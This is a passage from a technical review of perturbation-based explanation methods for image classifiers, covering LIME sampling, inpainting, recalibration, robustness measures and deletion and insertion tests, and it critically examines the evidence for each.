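Kleinlein and colleagues partly concede the objection, writing that their result "may seem somewhat trivial", but reply that the idea also applies to more complicated distributions. The experiment shows that the surrogate improves gradually by their measure, so a rough approximation of the true distribution may already help. But it doesn't show that distorted superpixels are such an approximation. For photographs, they had no true samples to fit a surrogate to, so they couldn't repeat the comparison. Instead, they measured how much the maps change when the photograph is distorted,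 which tests robustness.

The artificial data also lack anything like hiding a region, so they cannot reproduce the conflict between realism and removal.

More realistic samples can't improve the fit of LIME's surrogate to a linear classifier, because the surrogate already fits exactly with black patches. They can improve it only for classifiers that respond differently in different parts of the input space, as neural networks do.

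### True to the model or true to the data

Whether a surrogate should be fitted to likely images depends on the purpose of the explanation. An explanation can be true to the model, describing how the output responds to the inputs, including combinations that never occur in practice, or true to the data, describing how the output varies across images that do occur.

Suppose that a classifier responds only to a photographer's name, which appears in the corner of every horse photograph in the dataset and in no others. In realistic images, the horse and the name always occur together, so a surrogate with one coefficient for each can divide the effect between them in any way and fit equally well. To find out that only the name matters, an experimenter needs a horse without the name or the name without a horse, and the dataset contains neither. The seal study used unlikely images in this way, and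 its image of a seal in an office helped show that the detector didn't need ice or water.

Some researchers want explanations to reflect the data, including Ademi and colleagues, who want them to cover the model and the data distribution together, and Chang and colleagues, who average the model's output over plausible contents of a hidden region. In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) consider misleading outputs on altered images especially worrying when scientists use explanations to gain new knowledge. This use is also a reason to care about the data, since a biologist who trains a classifier to learn which markings distinguish two species is more interested in the species than in the classifier.

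Others put more weight on explaining the original model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* warns that retraining a classifier on patched images produces a different classifier, and that conclusions about it may not hold for the original. Qiu and colleagues doubt that inpainting can give reasonable explanations, since it replaces features with synthetic ones instead of removing them. Both papers still treat out-of-distribution samples as a problem, but a developer has to use some to find out whether the classifier would still recognise a horse without the photographer's name in the image.

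Distortion-based LIME partly meets both aims. It alters superpixels independently, so it can blur the name and leave the horse sharp, which helps to separate their effects. But it therefore ignores which features occur together in real photographs, and its samples are realistic only in texture and colour. Inpainting takes the surroundings into account and is truer to the data, but it mixes up the effects of features that occur together.

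### Weighting samples by how likely they are

Instead of making samples more realistic, an explainer can keep the patches and correct for their strangeness. Qiu and colleagues do this with an "inlier score" s, an estimate of how typical an altered image is. They train a second network on the original dataset and let h be the highest similarity between an image's internal features and those the network associates with any class. The score is then

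s = (h − h_grey) / (h_original − h_grey)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The original photograph gets a 1 and a completely grey image gets a 0. Training the second network on ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics cards, but it only has to happen once.

Qiu and colleagues multiply the classifier's output for each sample by its inlier score, s, and otherwise leave LIME, RISE and sliding occlusion unchanged. This lowers the outputs for unlikely images, but it doesn't give those images less influence on the explanation. In LIME, that would require multiplying the sample's regression weight by s. Lowering the outputs can also give a region a positive score when covering it doesn't change the classifier's output. For example, if sliding occlusion covers a piece of background, the class probability stays at 0.9 and the inlier score is 0.6, ordinary occlusion gives the region a score of 0,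 but the corrected version gives it 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The correction targets classifiers that are too confident about strange images. In the 2022 experiments, the patches more often made ResNet-50 stop predicting the correct class. Multiplying that class's probability by s lowers it further, which makes this error worse.

The results are mixed. Qiu and colleagues tested the new versions of RISE and occlusion on ResNet-50 and VGG16, using images from ImageNet and the smaller Pascal VOC dataset. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and averages the class probability, so a lower result is better. On this test, the correction improved three of eight comparisons and worsened five, including all four on Pascal VOC. For RISE with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average fell only from 0.116 to 0.113. The researchers argue that out-of-distribution images are also a problem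 for the test itself, and they propose a version that multiplies the probabilities by the inlier score. The correction improved all eight comparisons on that version, but the version favours the correction because both use the same score.

The largest gains came in the cases, about 7.4% of the total, where ordinary RISE fails because the class probability hardly depends on the mask. RISE then returns nearly the same map for every image. For such ImageNet images with ResNet-50, the correction raised the share of maps whose brightest pixel lay on the object from 79% to 95%. However, if the classifier's outputs are nearly constant, the variation in the corrected map has to come from the inlier score. The map then shows which regions must be visible for the second network to score the image as typical, and reveals little about the classifier.

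For LIME, the only systematic evidence is a survey in which 39 people compared maps for ten images where the two versions visibly differed. They preferred the corrected maps on all five criteria, including trust and understanding. Their preferences show which maps seem more convincing, but not which describe the classifier better.

### Recalibrating the classifier

ReCalX, the method of Decker and colleagues, corrects the outputs using the true labels of altered images. It builds on temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores zₖ (one for each class k) by a number T before converting them into probabilities:

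pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident. With two classes, T = 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75. The order of the classes stays the same, so the prediction doesn't change.

Standard temperature scaling uses one temperature, fitted to clean images. ReCalX sorts altered images into ten bins by the fraction of features altered and fits a separate temperature for each bin. Decker and colleagues needed only 200 labelled images, each altered ten times per bin. When zeros replaced the altered features, the largest calibration error fell to 0.030 for SigLIP and to 0.013 or less for the other three classifiers. With blur, it fell to 0.014 or less for all four. Recalibrating the outputs therefore removed blur's advantage for DenseNet121 and the Vision Transformer, without any change to the patches.

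The explanations also became more stable. On 200 images, the average change in LIME's explanations when a photograph was slightly altered fell by 12% to 23% with zeros and by 9% to 13% with blur. Blur gave steadier maps than zeros for only two of the four classifiers before recalibration, and for none afterwards. Part of the improvement could be mechanical if the measure doesn't adjust for the size of the scores, because less confident outputs produce smaller scores, which change less in absolute terms.

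There is less evidence that the maps describe the classifier better. Decker and colleagues compared maps with the regions that people consider important and with boxes around the objects. For LIME with zeros, the rank correlation with human judgements rose by only 0.007 to 0.017, depending on the classifier, and the share of positive scores inside the box rose by less than one percentage point. The gains were larger for Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. Neither measure shows what the classifier relied on. In a more direct test, they removed the features with the highest scores and retrained the model, but they used tables of numbers instead of images. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the model's error measure by 33% when the features were scored with ReCalX and by 24% when they were scored without it.

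Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort an individual explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated classifier is at most

2C + √(8 log(1/δ))

where C is the largest calibration error. For a confidence of 95%, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a class probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference can never exceed 4. At that confidence level, the bound would hold however badly calibrated the classifier was, and it therefore gives no practical guarantee.

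With recalibration, the surrogate describes the classifier together with a correction that the deployed system doesn't use. This correction can differ between samples because the temperature depends on how many regions were altered. When LIME decides by coin flip whether to alter each of a hundred superpixels, nearly all samples fall into the two bins on either side of one half, so few of the ten temperatures are used. Decker and colleagues justify the correction by showing that it preserves the information that the outputs carry about the true label. This is a good argument if the explanation should be true to the data, but someone who wants to know what the deployed classifier does with a given image needs its original outputs, even if they are miscalibrated.

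In a more recent method, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) freeze the classifier and train a linear layer on its outputs. They report that on medical benchmarks, including images, this reduces missingness bias about as well as retraining or changing the architecture, and sometimes better. They conclude that the bias can be treated as a superficial artifact of the outputs and need not be a deep flaw in what the network has learned. If that holds for ordinary photographs too, there is less reason to replace patches with distortions to avoid missingness bias. But unlike a single temperature, a linear layer can change the top prediction, because it can combine the scores of different classes.

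## Robustness of the explanation

Most of the evidence that distortion-based sampling improves LIME's explanations of photographs concerns robustness. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME's variants, says that explanations can vary for several reasons, including random sampling, minor changes in the input and the perturbation process. Drawing new random masks should not change an explanation at all, because the photograph and the classifier stay the same. If the photograph is blurred or made noisy, the explanation should change only as far as the classifier treats the altered copy differently. Using a different replacement operator may change the explanation for good reason, because blacking out a patch tests something different from blurring it lightly.

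### New random masks

To find out how much the random masks matter, researchers explain the same image several times and compare the results. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* keeps the superpixels fixed, runs LIME R times and computes

consistency = (2 / (R(R − 1))) Σ ρ(βᵃ, βᵇ)

where βᵃ and βᵇ are the coefficients from two runs, ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, and the sum covers every pair of runs. The result is 1 if all runs rank the superpixels identically. Rank correlation ignores the size of the coefficients, so an explainer can't improve its score by shrinking them all.

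Estimates of LIME's repeatability differ widely. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li explained ResNet-18's predictions for 100 ImageNet images, using ten random seeds. With σ = 0.25 and more than 2,000 masks, LIME's lists of the top 20 superpixels had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4, so two lists typically shared 11 or 12 superpixels. In *Inpainting Insights*, ten runs of LIME ranked the ten most important superpixels very similarly (Kendall's W of 0.889). The measures may account for part of the gap, because a list of 20 includes more superpixels with nearly equal scores than a list of ten.

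Tan, Tian and Li attribute the instability to small sample weights. Their formula gives a sample with *a* altered superpixels the weight exp(−*a*/σ²), which is about 10⁻⁷⁰ if 10 of 20 superpixels are altered. The ridge penalty then dominates the regression and pushes all coefficients towards zero. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the software's default, the same sample has a weight of 0.5 and the penalty hardly matters. Tan, Tian and Li also found that LIME became more stable at this σ when they removed the weights. This suggests that their experiments used their formula rather than the default, because cosine weights vary too little for removing them to make much difference.

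One version of GLIME draws masks with small changes more often, instead of altering each superpixel with a probability of one half and weighting the samples afterwards. Tan, Tian and Li report stable explanations from only 200 to 400 samples. But with σ = 0.25, their formula gives each superpixel about a one in nine million chance of being altered. If the software follows the formula, 400 samples of an image with 100 superpixels would almost certainly all be unaltered. The map would then be the same every time and contain no information about which regions matter.

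Drawing more samples can also make LIME repeatable. *S-LIME* (2021) uses hypothesis tests to determine how many samples an explanation needs, but this takes much more computing time.

### A distorted copy of the photograph

Comparing a clean photograph with a distorted copy is harder, because LIME segments each image separately. Noise or blur can move the boundaries, so a superpixel in one image may have no counterpart in the other. In *Explainers in the Wild*, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) therefore compare the saliency maps pixel by pixel. Their explanation distance is

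d = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵤ (Eₖ(u) − Ẽₖ(u))²

where Eₖ(u) is the coefficient for class k of the superpixel that contains pixel u, Ẽₖ(u) is the value at the same pixel in the map of the distorted copy, and K is the number of classes explained.

The robustness test used 70 photographs from ImageNet and distorted copies of them from ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression at five strengths. It included a copy only if the classifier, InceptionV3, gave it the same two most probable classes as the original, and both classes were explained. This left 2,171 pairs of an original and a copy, across 19 types of distortion. Half of the copies at the mildest strength met this condition but only 16% at the strongest, so more than half of the pairs come from the two mildest strengths.

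Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez changed D, the distance that determines each sample's weight, rather than trying to make the samples more realistic. They replaced the cosine distance between masks with a perceptual distance between the sample and the image being explained, and tested two such distances. MS-SSIM compares the local statistics of two images at several scales. The normalised Laplacian pyramid distance (NLPD) splits each image into layers of finer and coarser detail, adjusts each layer for local contrast, and compares the layers. With either distance, a sample that flattens fifty superpixels of clear sky gets more weight than one that flattens fifty of fur.

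| Distance used for the weights | Mean explanation distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1,181 | 1,012 |
| MS-SSIM | 739 | 745 |
| NLPD | 756 | 704 |

If the maps had InceptionV3's usual 299 × 299 pixels, a distance of 1,181 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.11 between the coefficients at a pixel, and 739 to a difference of 0.09. Both perceptual distances, NLPD and MS-SSIM, did better than cosine for every type of distortion. NLPD did best for local damage such as shot noise and spatter, and MS-SSIM did best for smoothing such as defocus and zoom blur.

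The standard deviations are about as large as the means. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez point out that the same distortion can affect two photographs very differently. An elastic distortion bends the straight lines of a fence and changes its segmentation, but a distorted picture of the sea looks much like the original. Perceptual weighting did better for all 19 types of distortion, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, although all the pairs come from the same 70 photographs.

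The reason the weighting helps is less clear. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez expect it to favour the most informative features regardless of the distortion. But D compares each sample with the image LIME made it from, so it never compares the clean photograph with the distorted copy.

Some of the instability may come from the segmentation. *LIMEcraft* (2021), a variant of LIME with handcrafted superpixels, describes a test that adds increasing noise to an image of the digit 7 and measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting maps. LIME and LIMEcraft gave comparable maps under weak noise, but LIME's changed more under strong noise. The test used only one image. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez leave it to others to try a more robust segmentation.

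### Matching the sampling to the distortion

Kleinlein and colleagues used the same explanation distance to test their distorted samples. Their images came from TID2008, a dataset for testing measures of image quality, which contains 25 pictures and copies of them distorted at four strengths. They chose three of its 17 types of distortion (Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and contrast changes), which gave them 100 copies of each type. They explained only the Vision Transformer's most probable class, and they do not mention excluding copies for which that class changed. If it did change, the maps for the original and the copy may explain different classes.

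They explained each clean picture and its distorted copy with the same replacement operator and weighting. They compared mean-colour patches with noise, blur and contrast changes, and combined each with cosine weights and with weights based on 1 − MS-SSIM.

MS-SSIM weighting gave a lower average distance than cosine weighting for every combination of replacement operator and distortion. The choice of operator had a less consistent effect. With cosine weights, matching the operator to the distortion, for example by blurring superpixels to explain a blurred picture, gave smaller or similar distances compared with mean-colour patches and the other operators. This pattern did not hold with MS-SSIM weights. The poster's summary nevertheless recommends combining perceptual weights with perceptually meaningful sampling.

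The benefit of distorted samples in this experiment therefore depends on matching the operator to the photograph's distortion, which the user must know in advance. Someone with a grainy, slightly blurred photograph would have to decide whether grain or blur is the main problem before choosing an operator. Scores for photographs explained with different operators would also no longer be comparable.

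### Small coefficients give small distances

Multiplying all coefficients by s multiplies the explanation distance by s², but neither paper discusses this effect or describes normalising the maps before comparing them. Kleinlein and colleagues divide their average distances by the average for default LIME, but the result still depends on the size of the coefficients.

Perturbing with mild distortions can reduce the explanation distance without making the maps agree better, because mild distortions tend to produce small coefficients. For example, suppose LIME explains a linear classifier on a photograph and on a copy in which each superpixel has half the contrast, and finds the same superpixels in both. With mean-colour patches, a superpixel with the coefficient β in the photograph has β/2 in the copy, because the copy has half as much detail to remove. The squared difference is β²/4. If LIME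 instead halves the contrast of the superpixels it alters, which matches the distortion, the coefficients are β/2 and β/4, and the squared difference is β²/16. The explanation distance falls to a quarter, but the clean and distorted maps agree no better than before, because their patterns are identical with either perturbation.

A method can even have a smaller distance with worse agreement. The table compares two invented methods on an image with three superpixels of one pixel each. The last column gives the squared distance after dividing each map by its Euclidean norm.

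| Method | Map of the clean image | Map of the distorted copy | Distance | Distance after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong replacement | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Weak replacement | 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 | 0.005 | 1.09 |

The weak replacement reverses the ranking of the regions, yet its explanation distance is a tenth of the other replacement's. Patches can cause the same problem. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, grey patches caused near-zero probabilities. These lead to small coefficients, so even maps that look random from one run to the next would have a small explanation distance.

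Perceptual weighting can shrink the coefficients as well, through the ridge penalty. If n samples all have the weight π, the penalty multiplies each coefficient by roughly

(nπ/4) / (nπ/4 + λ)

where 1/4 is the variance of a coin flip. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez used 1,000 samples and a width of 0.25. In their formula, the cosine distance then gives a sample with half of its superpixels altered a weight of 0.25, and with LIME's default penalty (λ = 1) the factor is 0.98. A weight of 0.014 would reduce it to 0.78. That alone would lower the explanation distance by 37%, the whole improvement from 1,181 to 739. A sample gets this weight if its MS-SSIM with the original is about 0.5, which is plausible when half of the photograph is missing. Greying out only the bird in Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs already reduced the MS-SSIM to 0.731.

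This calculation shows only that shrinkage could be large enough to matter. Small and uneven weights also make the fit depend on fewer samples, which adds random variation and would increase the distance. Shrinkage probably does not explain the gains that Kleinlein and colleagues found with mild distortions, because a lightly blurred sample closely resembles the original, so its MS-SSIM weight is near 1 and the penalty has little effect. The size of the coefficients alone also cannot explain why a matched distortion did at least as well as the other distortions under cosine weights.

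Two other effects that have little to do with robustness to distortion can contribute to the explanation distance. If LIME draws new masks for each image, two explanations of the same clean photograph will also differ. Neither paper reports how large this difference is, so it is unclear how much of the 1,181 comes from the distortions. The classifier's output can also change while its top classes stay the same. If the probability of the top class falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the distorted copy, smaller coefficients correctly describe that change.

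Normalising each map would remove the effect of size, and reporting the distance between repeated runs would show how much the random masks change the map. Even so, a method that produced the same map for every image would have a distance of zero, so a distance of zero does not by itself show that a map explains the classifier.

### Changing the perturbation

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether inpainting makes sliding occlusion less sensitive to the size of the square. They made explanation maps for 1,000 images using squares of five widths, from 5 to 53 pixels, and compared the maps. Inpainted squares gave more consistent maps than grey ones when measured by structural similarity and a comparison of edge directions, but the two were about equally consistent when measured by rank correlation.

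A more detailed study of these choices comes from flood detection. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, explained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They trained and tested it on about 450 hand-labelled images of eleven floods, each 512 × 512 pixels. They altered one region at a time and scored it by

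r = (1/N) Σᵤ (f(x)ᵤ − f(x̃)ᵤ)

where f(x)ᵤ is the probability of water at pixel u, and the sum runs over the N pixels that the network originally labelled as water, except those inside the altered region. A positive score means that the region supports the detection of water elsewhere in the image.

The experiments used squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, superpixels of similar sizes, and five replacement operators. None of the operators blurs the image, adds noise or lowers contrast. The closest to a distortion is shuffling, which keeps a region's pixel values but destroys their arrangement.

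| Replacement | Typical map with 32 × 32 squares |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the radar channel | Mostly positive scores, higher for background than for water |
| Mean value of the background | Signs vary from scene to scene |
| One random value based on nearby pixels | Like the background mean, but more varied locally |
| Patch from another image | Like the background mean, with stronger contrast between water and background |
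| The region's own pixels, shuffled | High scores along the water's edge |

Water usually looks dark in these images, so filling a region with the lowest value makes it look like water instead of removing its content. The next three replacements gave similar maps, but this is weak evidence that those maps are right. Most of the dataset is background, so a random value or a patch from another image usually inserts background too.

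The two methods disagreed most clearly in scenes with wide rivers and a fairly even mix of water and background. With the background mean, water supported the prediction and background counted against it. Shuffling reversed the signs, even though the network and images were the same. Neither result is necessarily wrong, because replacing water with background removes the evidence of water, whereas shuffling the interior of a river keeps its dark pixels and changes only its texture.

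Schlegel and Hänsch also found that the signs of the scores differed between groups of scenes. In images that were mostly water, replacement with the background mean gave water negative scores. However, they sorted the images into five groups partly by their average scores for this replacement, so some of the contrast between groups results from the sorting. This does not affect comparisons between replacements within the same group.

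Larger squares also produced larger scores, presumably because a square 128 pixels wide covers a sixteenth of the image and one 8 pixels wide covers 1/4,096. Maps made with small squares would therefore tend to look more robust when measured by the explanation distance, whether or not they agreed better. Large squares often cover both water and background, and a single score can't separate the two. Superpixels reduced this problem when they followed the outline of a river.

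To check whether the maps reflect what the network uses, Schlegel and Hänsch removed regions from 44 test images, in order from highest to lowest score. They tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and labelled water and is 1 for a perfect match. They first removed regions by adding Gaussian noise, but the network labelled noisy regions as water regardless of their original content and no longer detected real water reliably. Noise was therefore not neutral here, although Kleinlein and colleagues recommend it as one of the distortions for photographs. Schlegel and Hänsch instead replaced water with the mean value of background, and background with the mean value of water.

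For maps made with the lowest value, the Dice score stayed near 0.8 at first and dropped sharply only after about 60% to 95% of the ranked regions were removed, depending on the group. The area under the curve was typically above 0.7, which suggests that the top-ranked regions mattered little. The background mean and the two similar replacements did better in the two groups where they ranked water highest. The Dice score fell to about 0.3 after 30% of the regions were removed in one of these groups and 10% in the other. In the other three groups, the area under the curve was about 0.6 to 0.7. With shuffling, the area was near 0.7 in the two groups with the most water and near 0.3 in the other three.

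Schlegel and Hänsch warn that the good results for shuffling may be a coincidence. A 32 × 32 square often covers a narrow river and both its banks, so shuffling mixes water with background and destroys the boundary. The river then gets a high score because the network relies on clear boundaries, and the map does well on the test because it ranks water first.

The test also favours maps that rank water first because it turns the removed water into background and then measures how much water the network still finds, including where the removed water used to be. The maps' scores leave out the altered region and measure only its effect elsewhere, so a map could describe those effects correctly and still do badly on the test. Schlegel and Hänsch do not name any of the five replacements as the most faithful overall, and recommend justifying the choice for each application.

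## Faithfulness to the classifier

The removal test in the flood study is a variant of the deletion test. The deletion test alters an image's pixels or regions in order from the highest score to the lowest and averages the class probability over all the steps. A low average counts as good, because the probability drops early if the output depends on the top-ranked regions. The insertion test starts with every region altered and restores the original pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise early and a high average counts as good.

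Both tests must replace the altered pixels with something, so they need their own replacement operator, which papers usually call a baseline. Suppose a linear classifier returns 1 for a photograph with three regions: a uniform sky, an animal's head and its fur. Blacking out a region lowers the output by 0.5 for the sky, 0.3 for the head and 0.2 for the fur. Blurring a region lowers it by 0 for the sky, 0.1 for the head and 0.2 for the fur.

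For a linear classifier, these drops are also LIME's coefficients. LIME with black patches therefore ranks the sky first, the head second and the fur last, and LIME with blur reverses the order. The table shows the classifier's output during a deletion test of each map.

| Replacement in the test | Replacement used for the map | Nothing altered | One region altered | Two regions altered | All three altered | Average |
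|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Black | Blur | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.575 |
| Blur | Black | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Blur | Blur | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Each map does better when the test uses the replacement that produced it, and this holds for insertion too. If the insertion test starts from a black image, the map made with black averages 0.575 and the one made with blur averages 0.425. If it starts from a blurred image, the map made with black averages 0.8 and the one made with blur averages 0.9.

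### Why a matching replacement wins

For a linear classifier and an image with n regions, the average of the deletion curve is

f(x) − (1/(n + 1)) Σₖ (n + 1 − k) βₖ

where βₖ is the drop in output from altering the region that the map ranks in place k. Regions altered early have the largest multipliers, so the average is lowest when the map ranks the regions by β. If LIME uses the same replacement as the test, its coefficients are exactly these drops, and no other map can get a better result. The test therefore can't show whether LIME's replacement was a good choice.

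Each map in the example correctly describes the effect of its own replacement, so neither is wrong. Unrealistic images don't cause the disagreement, because a linear classifier responds to a given change the same way whatever the rest of the image looks like.

Ademi and colleagues found the same pattern with a neural network when they tested POMELO, their method that generates whole new versions of an image. They ran deletion and insertion tests, which they call "descriptive accuracy", with five replacements: black, grey, each superpixel's mean colour, blur and inpainting. All pixels in a superpixel have the same score, so they altered tied pixels in random order and ran each test ten times. Each perturbation method produced the best-scoring maps when the test used the same replacement. They were reluctant to draw conclusions from the scores and called for new measures that don't favour particular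 replacements.

POMELO's samplers change the whole image and have no matching replacement, so these tests may put them at a disadvantage. Ademi and colleagues prefer inpainting because it takes the surrounding pixels into account and so captures interactions between features. But this choice would presumably favour maps made with inpainting. It also makes insertion harder to interpret, because the model generates nearly the whole starting image.

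These experiments compare blurred superpixels directly with flat patches, and neither is better overall. They don't test weak noise or lower contrast. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez's results with perceptual weights and Kleinlein and colleagues' results with distorted superpixels don't show how faithful explanations are when made with weak noise or lower contrast, because the explanation distance measures robustness, not faithfulness.

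### How the replacement changes the ranking

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, investigated how much the outcome of these tests depends on the replacement. They compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet50, and used 11 replacements in all:

- **Flat colours:** zero, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, and the average colour of the image.
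- **Random values:** values from a uniform distribution or from a bell curve.
- **Shuffled pixels:** pixels moved at random across the whole image or within a small area.
- **Scrambled frequencies:** a Fourier transform describes the image as a sum of waves, and the replacement randomly rearranges either their strengths or their phases, which determine where the crests lie.

None of these is a blur, a reduction in contrast or weak noise. Shuffling and scrambling come closest to a distortion because they reuse the image's own content, but they destroy far more of it than a light blur does.

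The deletion test's ranking depended strongly on the replacement. Picard and colleagues warn that researchers could choose a replacement that favours a particular method. Deletion was just as unreliable for a Vision Transformer, which they tested with nine replacements. *Does Explainability Transfer?* lists inconsistent replacements among the reasons studies of explanation methods report conflicting findings.

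Picard and colleagues also prove that, for a linear classifier, the best map depends on how the test alters pixels. If the test sets pixels to zero, altering pixel u lowers the output by λᵤxᵤ, the pixel's weight times its value. The best order ranks pixels by this product, as sliding occlusion and RISE do for such a classifier. If the test instead adds random values between 0 and 1, the output changes by λᵤ/2 on average, so only the pixel's weight matters.

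The paper concludes that the plain gradient, which ranks the largest weights first, is optimal in this second case. The arithmetic suggests the opposite order, because the added values brighten the pixels and raise the output wherever the weight is positive. The output would fall earliest if the test started with the most negative weights. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, since the best order still differs between the two replacements.

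Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion for the ResNet50, although less so for the Vision Transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measure how unusual an image is for a network by comparing the internal activations it produces with those of the nearest training image. By this measure, 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas 80% of the deletion score comes from images that are still in-distribution. Insertion starts from a completely altered image, so a map does well if it makes the image familiar again in few steps, and the score largely reflects how the network responds to unfamiliar images.

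In 2024, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed combining the tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a measure they called symmetric relevance gain. Pihlgren and Främling graded their soft-mask maps in an equivalent way. Blücher and colleagues reported more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues, using ten replacements and 12 explanation methods, found the measure as unstable as the separate tests. They suspect that the earlier study lacked replacements that remove a lot of information. In the example with the sky, the head and the fur, each test still favors the map made with its own replacement after subtraction. The map made with black scores 0.15 in the black test and −0.1 in the blur test, while the map made with blur scores −0.15 and 0.1.

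### A replacement fitted to the network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes a region's information and keeps the image in-distribution. They measure the remaining information by the size of the logits, the network's class scores before it converts them into probabilities. None of the existing replacements met both requirements, and those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data.

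They add that an image made entirely of the replacement should give every class nearly the same logit. This is stricter than Brunke and colleagues' neutrality requirement, which concerns only the class under study. Picard and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on images filled with each of eight replacements, and report that it confidently predicted a class for most of them. A region that looks empty to a person can therefore be evidence for a class. For instance, if a network classified a plain grey image as a particular object, a deletion test that replaced pixels with grey in a photograph of that object would end with a high probability, however good the map was.

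Their solution is to compute a separate replacement image for each network. They look for an image that produces zero activations in the network's second-to-last layer, so that the final layer receives no information and its outputs consist only of its constant terms. To make the image resemble natural ones, they fix the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases φ, minimising

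‖g(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

where g is the network up to its second-to-last layer, r contains the fixed strengths, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the frequencies back into an image. The resulting images differ considerably between networks.

The new replacement removed information more efficiently than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data. Part of this advantage comes from its design. The search pushes activations towards zero, and the logits depend directly on those activations. Picard and colleagues point out that zero activations also limit the distance to the nearest training image. They acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image. Doing better on both requirements also doesn't show that the deletion test now ranks explanation methods correctly, because nobody knows the correct ranking.

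### The case against inpainting in tests

An inpainting model also seems to meet both requirements, but Picard and colleagues advise against using one. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky" because of the snow in the background, and a faithful map gives the snow the highest scores. When the deletion test removes the snow, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The probability of "husky" stays high, so the faithful map does badly on the test. When the test later removes the dog, the inpainting model fills that gap with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". Inpainting would suit a classifier that relies on the animal, but the experimenter would have to know before the test that the classifier does this.

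Picard and colleagues also show that inpainting can hide a difference between maps. One map selected scattered, random-looking pixels, while another selected pixels in a more structured pattern. A diffusion model restored much the same content in both cases, so the two maps would get similar deletion scores. Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement used in tests shouldn't depend on the image, at least until more reliable generative models are available.

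Ademi and colleagues prefer inpainting because the fill depends on the surrounding pixels, and Picard and colleagues reject it for the same reason. The right choice depends on what the test should measure, as it does when an explainer uses inpainting.

### Artifacts and lost information

When deleting a region lowers the probability, the cause may be the region's missing content or the strange appearance of the altered image. Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem in 2019 with ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trains a new network on the result and measures its accuracy. The altered images are no longer out-of-distribution for the new network because it was trained on images like them. Decker and colleagues used a similar test for ReCalX on tables of numbers.

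However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. If the original network recognised dogs by their ears, the new one may learn to recognise them by their tails, and its accuracy would stay high even though the map was right. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as it did with the band-aid. ROAD (Remove and Debias), from 2022, avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline harder to detect. This is still one particular replacement, and it somewhat resembles a blur, so ROAD may favour maps made with similar fills.

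Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to estimate how much of the drop comes from artifacts. They used a blur with a standard deviation of 14 pixels, strong enough to reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy to zero when it covered the whole image. They faced the same trade-off as Kleinlein and colleagues in choosing this strength.

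F is the accumulated loss of accuracy when the test blurs the highest-scoring pixels first, and U is the loss when it blurs the lowest-scoring pixels first. Each loss has a part due to missing information and a part due to artifacts. To separate these parts, each image was also blurred according to the map of a different, randomly chosen image, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. Such a map is unrelated to which pixels matter, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. Any difference between the losses measured with these shifted maps, Fˢ − Uˢ, should then come from artifacts.

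If artifacts are equally strong with borrowed maps and with the image's own, the artifact part of F is at most

δ = U + (Fˢ − Uˢ)

because the artifact part of U can't exceed U itself. In practice, Brocki and Chung took U and Uˢ from the explanation method with the smallest U, and counted a negative difference as zero. The table gives their results for the first 20% of pixels. The last column divides δ by F.

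| Explanation method | F × 100 | δ × 100 | Largest share due to artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 6% |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Random ranking | 2.1 | 0.8 | 38% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, and its squared version squares the gradients before averaging. All four methods beat a random ranking by more than the possible error. When the test continued to 40% of the pixels, artifacts could account for at most 6% to 13% of the loss, depending on the method.

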